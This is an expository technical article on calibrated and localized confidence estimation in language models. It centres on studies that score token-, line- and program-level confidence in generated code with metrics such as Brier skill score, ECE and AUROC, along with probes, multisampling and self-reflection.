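# Calibrated self-assessment and localized uncertainty estimation in language models

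## What it means for a model to know which parts of its answer may be wrong

Some of the text a large language model generates is wrong. Calibrated self-assessment aims to produce a probability that the text is correct, and to make that probability match how often such text is correct. Localized uncertainty estimation does the same for smaller parts of the text, such as each line of a program or each step of a calculation. Most of the research uses code and question answering, because a test suite or an answer key can determine whether the output is correct.

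*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) gives an example. GPT-4o had to write a function that circularly shifts the digits of a number to the right, and returns the digits reversed if the shift is larger than the number of digits. Its function is correct except for one token on the third line, where it uses `>=` instead of `>`. As a result, shifting 12 by two places returns 21 instead of 12.

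Suppose a tool reports a 40% chance that a whole function is correct. That number helps a programmer decide whether to review the function, but not where to look for the fault. A tool that reports 0.30 for the third line and 0.97 for the others also shows where to start reading. There is some evidence that people benefit from this. In a preregistered study with 30 programmers, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared plain code completions with two kinds of highlighting. One marked the tokens the model had found least probable, and the other marked the tokens that a separate model expected a programmer to edit. Highlighting the likely edits led to faster work and more targeted changes. The sample is small, but the result suggests that highlighting helps only if the number behind it tracks what will need changing.

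### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence, from here on, means the probability that a model or method gives to an output, or to a part of it, being correct. Confidence is calibrated if, among all items with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. With $Y=1$ for a correct item and $Y=0$ for an incorrect one, that is

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that the method uses.}$$

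Discrimination differs from calibration. It is how well confidence separates correct items from incorrect ones, whatever the absolute level of the numbers. A method can have either property without the other. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a method which always reports the base rate (the overall share of correct items) is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling items apart. In this literature, a model "knows" which parts of its answer may be wrong if someone can get confidence numbers from it that have both properties.

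The item can be a token, a line, a sentence, a factual claim, a reasoning step or the whole answer, and each level needs its own definition of "correct". Gros and Devanbu count a token as correct if the smallest repair they could find leaves it unchanged, and a line or program as correct only if all its tokens are. The base rate of correct items therefore depends heavily on the level. If one line of a 50-line program is wrong, 98% of its lines are correct, but the program as a whole counts as incorrect.

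Multiplying the confidences of the parts also doesn't reliably give the confidence of the whole. Ten lines at 0.95 each give $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$ for the block, but only if the errors are independent. Lin and colleagues give an example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 per step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 0.25. But the true chance that both steps succeed is 0.5 if both need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

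### Where the numbers come from

The confidence estimate that takes the least computation comes from the model's own token probabilities. A language model computes a probability for each token as it writes, and this can serve as the confidence for that token, or the lowest probability in a line can serve as the confidence for the line. Some commercial services do not give access to these probabilities. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also notes that scores built from them depend on the length of the text and mix up uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. For example, a model asked for the capital of France may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which lowers the score of each even though both give the same answer.

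Multisampling avoids the access problem. The model answers the same prompt several times with some randomness, and the confidence in each part of an answer is the share of the other answers in which it recurs. A token that recurs in three of five alternative programs has a confidence of 0.6. For short factual answers, one groups the samples by meaning and uses the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence. The drawback is that the computation required grows with the number of samples.

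A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes while it processes text. Each training example has labels showing which parts are correct and which are incorrect. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation when the model runs, but it requires those labels and access to the model's activations.

Finally, one can ask the model how confident it is. Its answer, called verbalized confidence, is a number or phrase written as text, often after self-reflection, a further pass over its finished output. This works with any model and requires little extra computation. The usual problems, according to Lin and colleagues, are that the numbers tend to be high and round and that they change with the wording of the request.

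In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) put the same questions to five small Qwen2.5 models (an open family from Alibaba) in three formats. The first asked for a confidence number from 0 to 100, and the second for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. The rank correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean the same ordering. In the third format, answering has a better expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed in 27% of the cases where they gave a confidence of 90 or higher in the first format. Larger models may be steadier, but a stated confidence number is clearly not a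 fixed quantity that any reasonable prompt will bring out.

### Scoring the numbers

Let $c_i$ be the confidence in item $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the item is correct and 0 if not, and let there be $N$ items. The Brier score is the mean squared difference:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. The trouble is that easy data make the score look good. Gros and Devanbu use the example of a rain forest where it rains nearly every day: a forecaster who says 95% each morning gets a low Brier score without any skill. The Brier skill score (BSS) corrects for this by comparing the score with that of a lazy method which always reports the base rate $\bar y$. The lazy method's Brier score is $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, so

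$$\text{BSS}=\frac{\bar y(1-\bar y)-\text{Brier}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}$$

A BSS of 1 is perfect, 0 means no improvement over the lazy method, and a negative value means the lazy method does better.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. One sorts the items into $M$ bins by confidence, with $B_m$ the set of items in bin $m$, and averages the gap between the share correct and the mean confidence in each bin:

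$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

If 80 of 100 lines of generated code are correct, assigning each line a confidence of 0.8, the base rate, gives a Brier score of $0.8\times0.2=0.16$.

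| Method | Confidence | Brier | BSS | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 for 80 lines (76 correct), 0.20 for 20 lines (4 correct) | 0.070 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.875 |
| B | 0.80 for every line | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.99 for every line | 0.196 | −0.23 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| D | same two groups as A, but 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.186 | −0.16 | 0.34 | 0.875 |

For method A, the 76 correct lines in the first group contribute $76\times0.05^2=0.19$ and the 4 incorrect ones contribute $4\times0.95^2=3.61$. In the second group, the 4 correct lines contribute $4\times0.80^2=2.56$ and the 16 incorrect ones contribute $16\times0.20^2=0.64$. The total is 7.00, or 0.070 per line.

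A and B both have an ECE of zero, but A is far more useful. A programmer who follows A rereads 20 lines and finds 16 of the 20 faults, while B gives no reason to check any line before another. Low ECE alone therefore doesn't show that a model can locate its errors, and a paper that reports only ECE leaves out what matters to someone looking for a bug.

The Brier score reflects the difference because it equals the calibration error, minus resolution (how far the groups' actual success rates spread around the base rate), plus the base-rate term $\bar y(1-\bar y)$. For A, the score is $0-0.09+0.16=0.07$. C has no resolution and misses the base rate by 0.19, so its score is $0.19^2-0+0.16=0.196$.

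Something close to method B appears in real data. Ghosh and colleagues compared sources of confidence on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. Stated confidence, after a calibration step, had a better ECE than agreement among ten samples (0.037 against 0.070), but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147) and half the resolution. The stated values had clustered near the base rate, and in nine of the ten model-and-dataset combinations in the comparison they never rose above 0.5.

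Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on the number of bins and how they are drawn. Lin and colleagues cite work in which that choice changed the ranking of methods. Small ECE differences between papers that use different binning therefore deserve little attention.

### Repairing the scale afterwards

Method D separates good lines from bad ones exactly as well as A, and still has a negative skill score, because its numbers are far too timid. This is a fixable fault. Platt scaling takes the raw score $z$ (for instance the log-odds of the original confidence, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$) and passes it through a logistic curve with two adjustable parameters:

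$$c'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

One fits the scale $a$ and the shift $b$ on a sample of items with known outcomes. For method D, $a\approx10.7$ and $b\approx-1.39$ turn 0.60 into 0.95 and 0.50 into 0.20, which makes D identical to A. The common method of temperature scaling is the special case with no shift, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains.

Platt scaling cannot create discrimination. As long as $a$ is positive, it preserves the order of the items and therefore AUROC. Method C gives every line 0.99, so the best any curve can do is move them all to 0.80, which produces method B. ECE drops from 0.19 to zero, but the scores still don't separate correct lines from wrong ones. Gros and Devanbu call this "bucket collapse" and report skill scores next to ECE because of it. The fit also depends on the labelled sample resembling the data the method is later used on,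 which is a constraint for code because projects can differ greatly.

### Scores that make honesty the best policy

Scores can also serve as training targets. Training then pushes a model towards whatever stated confidence scores best, so the best score should go to an accurate confidence. A scoring rule is called proper if its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

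The Brier score is proper, and the proof takes two lines. Let the true probability be $p$ and the stated confidence $q$. With probability $p$ the item is correct and the penalty is $(1-q)^2$; otherwise it is $q^2$. The expected penalty and its derivative are

$$E(q)=p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2, \qquad \frac{dE}{dq}=-2p(1-q)+2(1-p)q=2(q-p).$$

The derivative is zero only at $q=p$, and the second derivative is 2, so this is a minimum. Any deviation increases the expected loss by exactly $(q-p)^2$.

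Some reasonable-looking penalties do not reward honest confidence. If an item is correct with probability $p$ and the model reports confidence $q$, the absolute difference between confidence and outcome has an expected value of $p(1-q)+(1-p)q=p+q(1-2p)$. When $p$ is above one half, this falls steadily as $q$ rises, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by claiming certainty. At $p=0.8$, reporting 0.8 gives an expected penalty of 0.32, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.20. The logarithmic score, which is $-\ln q$ for a correct item and $-\ln(1-q)$ for an incorrect one, is proper like the Brier score, but it has no upper limit.

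Two kinds of training recur in the experiments. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect examples of the output they want and adjust the model to make such output more likely. To teach confidence this way, someone must first choose a number for each example, perhaps 0.7 for a question that the model gets right in seven tries out of ten. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces attempts, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes attempts with higher reward more likely, so no target text is needed. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reward for reasoning tasks, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets the same 0 as a confident error, so guessing is always worthwhile. The stated confidence doesn't affect the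 reward unless one adds a scoring rule for it, as the paper goes on to do.

### The 2022 starting point

Much of the current work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper that tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters were well calibrated. For open questions, the model wrote an answer, then was shown the question and its answer again and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true", called P(True), was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50% without examples in the prompt, but became reasonably calibrated with some worked examples. Showing the model several of its other attempts helped further on short answers, and less on code and long mathematical solutions.

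They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, and called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia alone, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.69 on Python functions. Adding Python and two other tasks to the training data raised the Python score to 0.88. When the task was to give the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained model's predictions had a Brier score of 0.43, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

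Kadavath and colleagues worked almost entirely with base models, which have only learned to predict text. When they tried a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, its probabilities were badly off, though a single temperature adjustment corrected most of the error on three tests. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) suggest that base models do well because ordinary text prediction minimizes the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. If a base model put 70% of its probability on one answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away would lower its training loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument assumes that the model can tell in advance how its answers will be distributed. In their experiments, base models that answered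 directly were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, but instruction tuning with RL and writing out a chain of reasoning first each broke this calibration. Both papers test confidence only in whole answers, not in individual lines or sentences.

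## Line and token confidence in generated code: the minimal-patch experiment

Testing a model's confidence in one line of a program is harder than testing its confidence in a whole answer, because a failed test doesn't show which lines are wrong. Gros and Devanbu repair each failing program with the smallest change they can find and label whatever they changed as wrong. They use these labels to compare token probabilities, multisampling, probes and self-reflection on the same programs. They do not retrain the language models, so the results show how much information about errors one can get from existing models.

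### How a failing program gets its labels

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for code, write the programs. Each model attempts 1,775 problems once at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token.

The problems come from four collections. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain short, self-contained Python functions, and LiveCodeBench contains contest problems. RepoCod is the closest to real software work. According to Purdue University's *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (2024), it has 980 problems from 11 real projects, more than 58% of which require context from elsewhere in the file or repository. Gros and Devanbu use 200 of these problems, leaving out those that need a network connection, take too long to test, give unstable test results or are very large.

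Labelling then takes four steps:

1. Hidden tests run on each program. If it passes them all, every token in it counts as correct.
2. If it fails, two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, try to repair it. They get information that the original model did not have: details of the failed tests, longer instructions and, where one exists, a reference solution. Some prompts ask for a full rewrite and others for a focused edit.
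3. Of the repairs that pass all the tests, the researchers keep the one that changes or inserts the fewest lines. This is the minimal patch. If no repair passes, they use the reference solution instead, and if there is no reference solution either, they discard the program.
4. A standard diff algorithm compares the original program with the patch. A token counts as correct if the patch keeps it and inserts nothing directly before it.

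The insertion rule handles omissions. If a program lacks a necessary check, none of its tokens is wrong, so the rule marks the token after the gap as the error.

In the circular-shift function, the diff marks `>=` as the only wrong token, so the third line and the whole program are also labeled wrong. Accurate labels depend on finding a small repair. A fixer could also have rewritten the function from scratch and passed the tests, but the diff would then have marked many correct tokens as wrong.

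Gros and Devanbu describe code as failing to match the user's intent rather than as having a "bug". Given a vague prompt, a model can write reasonable code that fails the hidden tests because the user wanted something else. Such code gets the same labels as a plain mistake, even though the most careful reading of it would not reveal the problem.

The table gives the result for GPT-4o. The last column is an estimate, calculated from the number of patches and their average size.

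| Collection | Solved | Failing, repaired by a model | Failing, compared with the reference | Discarded | Tokens labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 139 of 164 (85%) | 22 | 2 | 1 | 2% |
| MBPP+ | 273 of 356 (77%) | 54 | 26 | 3 | 17% |
| LiveCodeBench | 361 of 1,055 (34%) | 293 | 0 | 401 | 28% |
| RepoCod (sample) | 49 of 200 (24%) | 65 | 84 | 2 | 49% |
| All | 822 of 1,775 (46%) | 434 | 112 | 407 | 30% |

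This leaves 1,368 programs with about 152,000 tokens. Qwen solved 34% of the problems overall and 16% of those from RepoCod. Its data consist of 1,355 programs with about 120,000 tokens.

Neither fixer could repair the 401 discarded LiveCodeBench programs, so the data lack many of the hardest cases. On RepoCod, more than half of the failing programs got their labels from the reference solution. Model-written repairs there change 28% of a program's tokens on average, whereas the reference solutions differ from the generated programs in 64% of the tokens, and surely not all of those tokens are faults.

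### How each method produces its numbers

The token-probability method sets a line's confidence to the lowest probability of any of its tokens. Gros and Devanbu also tried averages, which were worse calibrated before Platt scaling and gave essentially the same results after it. Uncertainty about wording distorts these numbers in code too. For example, a model that could equally well name a variable `result` or `output` gives a low probability to whichever name it picks.

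For multisampling, the model samples five more programs for the same prompt at temperature 0.8. A diff compares the original program with each of the five, and a token's confidence is the fraction of these comparisons in which it is unchanged, so the only possible values are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) earlier compared random samples to mark uncertain regions of code, but its goal was to maximize the expected usefulness of the suggestion, not to produce calibrated probabilities.

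A line's confidence is the average of its tokens' confidences. If a line's four tokens survive in 5, 5, 3 and 4 of the five samples, their confidences are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.8, with an arithmetic mean of 0.85 and a geometric mean of 0.83. The difference grows when a token survives in none of the samples, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. For GPT-4o, the arithmetic mean gave a raw BSS of 0.03 and the geometric mean gave −0.14. After scaling, the scores were almost equal, at 0.14 and 0.13. The paper describes its method as using the arithmetic mean, but its headline numbers fit the geometric mean, so the raw multisampling scores below are probably worse than the arithmetic mean would have given.

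The probes read the activations of a Qwen2.5-Coder model, in a version with either 0.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. For GPT-4o, whose activations are not public, the Qwen model reads the finished code and serves as an outside reviewer. Let $h_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$, taken from the middle layer of the network. A trained matrix $W$ reduces it to 32 numbers. For any set $T$ of tokens, such as those of a line, the probe takes the maximum of each of the 32 numbers over the set and feeds the result into a logistic regression:

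$$c(T)=\sigma\!\left(w^{\top}\max_{t\in T}\,(W h_t)+b\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Taking the maximum suits the labels because a line is wrong if any of its tokens is wrong, and one suspicious token is enough to make the maximum large. The same probe can therefore give a confidence for a token, a line or a whole program. The loss sums the Brier scores for all three levels, and training changes only $W$, $w$ and $b$. Because the language model stays fixed, the researchers can compute its activations once and store them.

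They tried many variants of this design, with other layers, loss functions and pooling methods. The choice of model that wrote the code explained about 60% of the variance in skill scores, and the choice of model that supplied the activations explained 19%. The loss function explained only 4% of the variance in skill, but 33% of the variance in raw ECE. The number of dimensions after the reduction, 32 or 64, made practically no difference.

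Self-reflection prompts the model that wrote the program with the code and a list of its lines. The model must return a list giving the probability that each line is correct and will stay unedited. It may reason in writing first. GPT-4o's responses averaged 432 tokens, and about 96% of them contained a valid list of the right length. For the rest, the researchers filled in the base rate. Because the prompt asks only about lines, each token receives its line's score, which limits how well the method can do at the token level. Even a perfect reviewer of the circular-shift function would give low confidence to every token on the third line, though only one of them is wrong.

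The methods also differ in latency and in how much labelled data they need. The five samples can run in parallel, while reflection can start only after the program is finished. Probes need over a thousand labelled programs for training, while the other methods need only enough labelled examples for Platt scaling.

### Results with all the programs pooled

For the scaled results, Gros and Devanbu fit the Platt curve on 80% of the data and apply it to the other 20%, five times over. The probes likewise train on four fifths of the programs and rate the remaining fifth. These are the line-level results for GPT-4o:

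| Method | Raw BSS | Raw ECE | AUROC | Scaled BSS | Scaled ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | −0.34 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Multisampling | −0.13 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Self-reflection | −0.18 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Probe on the 0.5B model | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Probe on the 7B model | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Without scaling, every method except the probes does worse than reporting the base rate for every line. This includes reflection, in which GPT-4o rates its own lines. But reflection's AUROC of 0.75 is almost as high as the smaller probe's, so its ratings order the lines fairly well. Most of the error is in the absolute values, which scaling on a modest labelled sample can largely correct.

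Reflection still has an ECE of 0.11 after scaling, several times that of the other methods. This suggests that no logistic curve fits the relation between its stated confidence and accuracy well. By contrast, token probability has a scaled ECE of 0.01 but a BSS of only 0.03, a case of bucket collapse.

With Qwen as the programmer, the probes do much better, with a BSS of 0.31 and 0.33 after scaling. Qwen's reflection is worse than GPT-4o's, with a BSS of −0.72 raw and 0.10 after scaling. Gros and Devanbu offer two explanations for the probes' success. The more convincing one is that Qwen makes more mistakes than GPT-4o, and perhaps more obvious ones. The other, that the probes read activations from the same model that wrote the code, can explain only a little, since the 0.5B probe reads a different network and still comes within 0.02 of the 7B one.

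They see the small probes as encouraging for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work exceeds what the supervisor could do. A 0.5B model can solve hardly any of these problems, yet a classifier on its activations gives useful ratings of GPT-4o's code.

The pooled scores should be read with care, because a method can get a positive score on these data without locating any errors. The share of wrong tokens ranges from about 2% in HumanEval+ to 49% in RepoCod. By the counts above, a method that only recognized which collection a program belongs to, and reported that collection's base rate for every token, would have a token-level BSS of about 0.06. That is more than the 0.05 that Gros and Devanbu mention as a conventional mark of a useful forecast in other fields.

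Or suppose a method knows which programs fail and nothing else. The failing programs contain roughly 100,000 of GPT-4o's 152,000 tokens, and some 45,000 of those are wrong. The method reports 1 for every token in a passing program and 0.55 for every token in a failing one. Its Brier score is

$$\frac{100}{152}\times0.55\times0.45\approx0.16,$$

compared with about 0.21 for the overall base rate, which makes a BSS of about 0.2. The real token-level scores after scaling were 0.11 for reflection, 0.13 for multisampling, and 0.14 and 0.17 for the probes.

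So these scores could in principle come from assigning low confidence to whole programs, without locating the fault. The methods probably do some of both. Scoring them only on failing programs would test this, but Gros and Devanbu do not do so. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) later included such a test.

### Simple functions and repository code

Scoring each collection separately, with its own base rate and Platt curve, changes the results. This test is harder for the probes, which train on the other three collections and then rate programs from the held-out one. Each cell gives the scaled line-level BSS for GPT-4o, then Qwen.

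| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 0.01 / −0.01 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.01 |
| Multisampling | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.03 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.13 |
| Self-reflection | 0.36 / 0.19 | 0.21 / 0.39 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Probe on the 0.5B model | 0.00 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.04 |
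| Probe on the 7B model | 0.00 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.11 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

The paper's most important result is that each method's performance depends on the code being assessed. Reflection is by far the best method for GPT-4o's short functions but close to useless on its repository code, while multisampling shows the opposite pattern. The probes lose most of their skill on unfamiliar collections, scoring 0.08 at best on RepoCod.

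GPT-4o's ratings on HumanEval+ did not need scaling. Their raw BSS was 0.37 and their AUROC was 0.94. But only 24 of its HumanEval+ programs contain errors, so a few cases could change the score considerably. With so few failures, the AUROC is also less impressive than it looks, because perfectly identifying the failing programs would give a token-level AUROC of about 0.95 without locating any faulty lines. Reflection's token-level AUROC was 0.90.

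On RepoCod, GPT-4o was severely overconfident, with a raw BSS of −0.98 and an ECE of 0.49. At the token level, about 51% of tokens were correct and the ECE was 0.36. If all of that error was overconfidence, the average confidence was about 0.87. Assigning 0.87 to every token would give a BSS of $-0.36^2/0.25\approx-0.52$, which matches GPT-4o's actual score. By this measure, its line-by-line ratings were no better than a single fixed number. The ratings did carry a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.60, but scaling raised the BSS to only 0.03.

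Multisampling had a token-level BSS of 0.17 on RepoCod, compared with 0.03 for reflection. For well-calibrated confidences, 0.17 is about what one would get by sorting the tokens into two equal groups, one with 72% of its tokens correct and the other with 30%. A score of 0.03 corresponds to groups with 60% and 42% correct. A programmer could use the multisampling groups to decide where to start reading, but would still find many errors among the tokens that the method rates highly.

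### Why the ranking reverses

Gros and Devanbu suggest that multisampling may work well on RepoCod because the models have trained on a lot of GitHub code, so the variation between samples reflects what they have learned about code in such a context. They also suggest that probes may need training examples with prompts that contain a full file, and that reflection may need a better prompt or special training. These explanations are all plausible, but we can infer somewhat more from the data.

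GPT-4o's reflection scores rank the four collections in the same order as its solve rates, which were 85% on HumanEval+, 77% on MBPP+, 34% on LiveCodeBench and 24% on RepoCod. Qwen solved slightly more of MBPP+ than of HumanEval+, 70% against 68%, and its reflection score was also higher on MBPP+. Four collections are too few to prove anything, but this is what one would expect if checking a line takes much the same knowledge as writing it. For example, a model that lacks information about how a project represents missing values would write the wrong line and then rate it as correct.

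Reflection may also have less information than multisampling. Its prompt template has slots for the code and the list of lines, but no separate slot for the task description or the rest of the repository. If the code slot held only the finished function, the model had to judge calls to helper functions without seeing their definitions, though this hardly matters for a short, self-contained function. Multisampling generates all its programs from the original prompt, with whatever context that prompt contained.

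The labels are another possible cause. In 84 of the 149 failing RepoCod programs, tokens are labeled wrong if they differ from what the project's developers wrote. Judging by average patch sizes, these programs supply about 80% of the wrong tokens in GPT-4o's RepoCod data. If GPT-4o wrote a sound loop where the developers used a library call, the diff marks the loop as wrong, and a reviewer who correctly approves it loses points. This problem affects multisampling less, because multisampling also compares texts. Code that can be written in many ways tends to vary between samples and to differ from the reference solution. Part of multisampling's lead on RepoCod may therefore come from predicting differences in style.

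The MBPP+ results are a reason not to make too much of this. About 70% of the wrong tokens there also come from comparisons with a reference solution, yet reflection scores 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Qwen. But the programs are short, so a model that recognizes that a five-line function is wrong can rate all five lines low, which matches a label that marks most of the function as wrong. On RepoCod the model would first have to recognize that the function fails, which again depends on knowing the project. The labels probably widen the gap, but it is hard to believe that they account for all of it. Separate scores for the 65 programs with a model-written repair and the 84 without one would settle the question, and they should be easy to calculate from the published data.

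Multisampling fails on HumanEval+ because almost all of the code is correct, and correct programs can still use different variable names or put the steps in a different order. Each such difference lowers the confidence in code that has nothing wrong with it. The raw BSS for GPT-4o was −2.55 at the line level and −4.66 at the token level. On RepoCod, where about half the tokens are wrong, disagreement between the samples is much better evidence of a fault. On any dataset, multisampling also misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. If GPT-4o writes `>=` in the circular-shift function every time, the faulty token gets a confidence of 1.

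Some of the probes' pooled skill must have come from recognizing the type of program. A probe trained on all four collections can learn that code in the style of RepoCod is often wrong, and this alone raises its score. When a collection is left out of training, the probe can rely only on what it has learned about errors in general, which gives a skill score between 0.00 and 0.08 for GPT-4o. In the paper's table, GPT-4o's worst case is HumanEval+, where neither probe shows any skill, although the text describes RepoCod as the worst case for the probes.

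The test measures how well probes transfer to a new kind of program, so it doesn't show that probes cannot work on repository code. The paper gives no separate RepoCod score for probes whose training data included RepoCod examples. The comparison with multisampling is also uneven, because only the probes depend on training data from a different kind of program. Still, a team that wants to use a probe on its own codebase should expect to collect labelled repairs from that codebase first. All the scaled scores in the table need some local labels anyway, because the Platt curves come from the collection under test.

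Since reflection and multisampling fail on different code, combining them is an obvious next step. Gros and Devanbu do not try it.

### Transfer to errors in ordinary text

Earlier research had found that training a model on insecure or buggy code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. This suggested to Gros and Devanbu that models may represent different kinds of error in related ways. If so, a probe trained only on code might detect false statements in ordinary language.

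The 0.5B probe, trained on GPT-4o's programs and patches, gave one confidence for each of 1,200 whole answers from HaluBench, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers from several domains. Its AUROC was 0.72, not far below the 0.76 of the pooled line-level results for code. Its confidences were too high, even with the Platt curve fitted on code. Fitting a new curve on HaluBench answers brought the BSS to 0.07.

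This ordering is surprisingly good for a classifier trained without labelled sentences. It is not evidence about localization, since the probe was not used to identify which part of an answer was false. Probes on later layers, or on the activations of the preceding token, transferred less well. The middle layer may hold a more general representation of error, but a single dataset is weak evidence for that.

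### Limits, and what has changed since

The patches are only approximately minimal, because two fixers found the smallest repair they could and a smaller one may exist. Gros and Devanbu suspect that no algorithm could determine in general whether a patch is minimal. The tests also have gaps, and a program that passes them counts as correct in every token, even if it has a bug.

The study also had no clean held-out test set. The researchers used cross-validation to compare many probe designs on the same programs for which they report results, so they may have favoured designs that happened to suit these data. They tried to reduce this bias by reporting a design with a middling score instead of the highest-scoring one. The large drop in performance on unseen collections is a better guide than the pooled results to how a probe would perform elsewhere.

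Both code-writing models are old now, and neither was at the frontier even when the experiment took place in 2025. If checking code depends on the same knowledge as writing it, a model that can solve most of RepoCod should also be better at reviewing code written for it. But its remaining mistakes would be the ones hardest for it to see. On a different task, in *FeatureArc* (2026), newer coding agents left earlier errors unnoticed in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, which gives little reason to expect the problem to go away by itself.

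The experiment would be difficult to repeat with the best current models, because the method relies on fixers stronger than the programmer. Gros and Devanbu suggest that human experts could do the repairs. About a thousand programs were enough to train the probes, and a large research group could afford to have experts repair that many.

It is also unclear how best to show such confidence to a programmer, since the paper evaluates the numbers but not their display. In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, a later study with 153 professional developers, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (including Gros and Devanbu) found a preference for colour-coded indicators over numbers.

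The most important untried option is to train the reflection itself. GPT-4o and Qwen rated their lines from a single prompt, with no examples and no feedback on the accuracy of earlier ratings. Gros and Devanbu leave reflection tuned by SFT or RL to future work, and expect that it could probably become competitive even on complex code. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) has since used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to examine and correct its own program without running any tests. But the model produces a corrected program without a probability for each line, so the work doesn't show whether training can give a model calibrated confidence in each line of repository code.

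## Finding the faulty line from a model's internal states

Gros and Devanbu's probes scored fairly well at finding wrong lines, but they could have done so partly by recognizing which programs fail. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a master's thesis by Thomas Klassert, tests the two abilities separately. Klassert trains probes to predict whether a whole program is correct, to find wrong lines in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs, and to rank the lines of a program that has already failed its tests.

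### What the probes read

Four open models write the programs: Qwen3-Coder, GPT-OSS-20B, Nemotron-3-Nano and Olmo 3.1 Instruct. Each gives ten responses to every problem in LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that require calls to common Python libraries, such as those for data analysis or plotting.

Klassert then runs each finished response through the model that wrote it and records the final layer's hidden state at selected tokens. In Qwen3-Coder, this is a vector of 2,048 numbers per token. The simplest probes feed a single vector, such as the one at the last token of the code, to either a small neural network or XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees. A third type, an LSTM, reads the vectors of all the code tokens in order. All ten responses to a problem go into the same split (training, validation or test), so a probe can't score well by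 memorizing problems.

### Predicting whether the whole program is correct

The table gives the AUROC of the best single-token probe on each collection. For the transfer results, it gives the AUROC of the best of six probes, two of which combine two tokens. All BigCodeBench figures are for prompts with the benchmark's short instructions.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | Trained on LiveCodeBench, tested on BigCodeBench | Trained on BigCodeBench, tested on LiveCodeBench |
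|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

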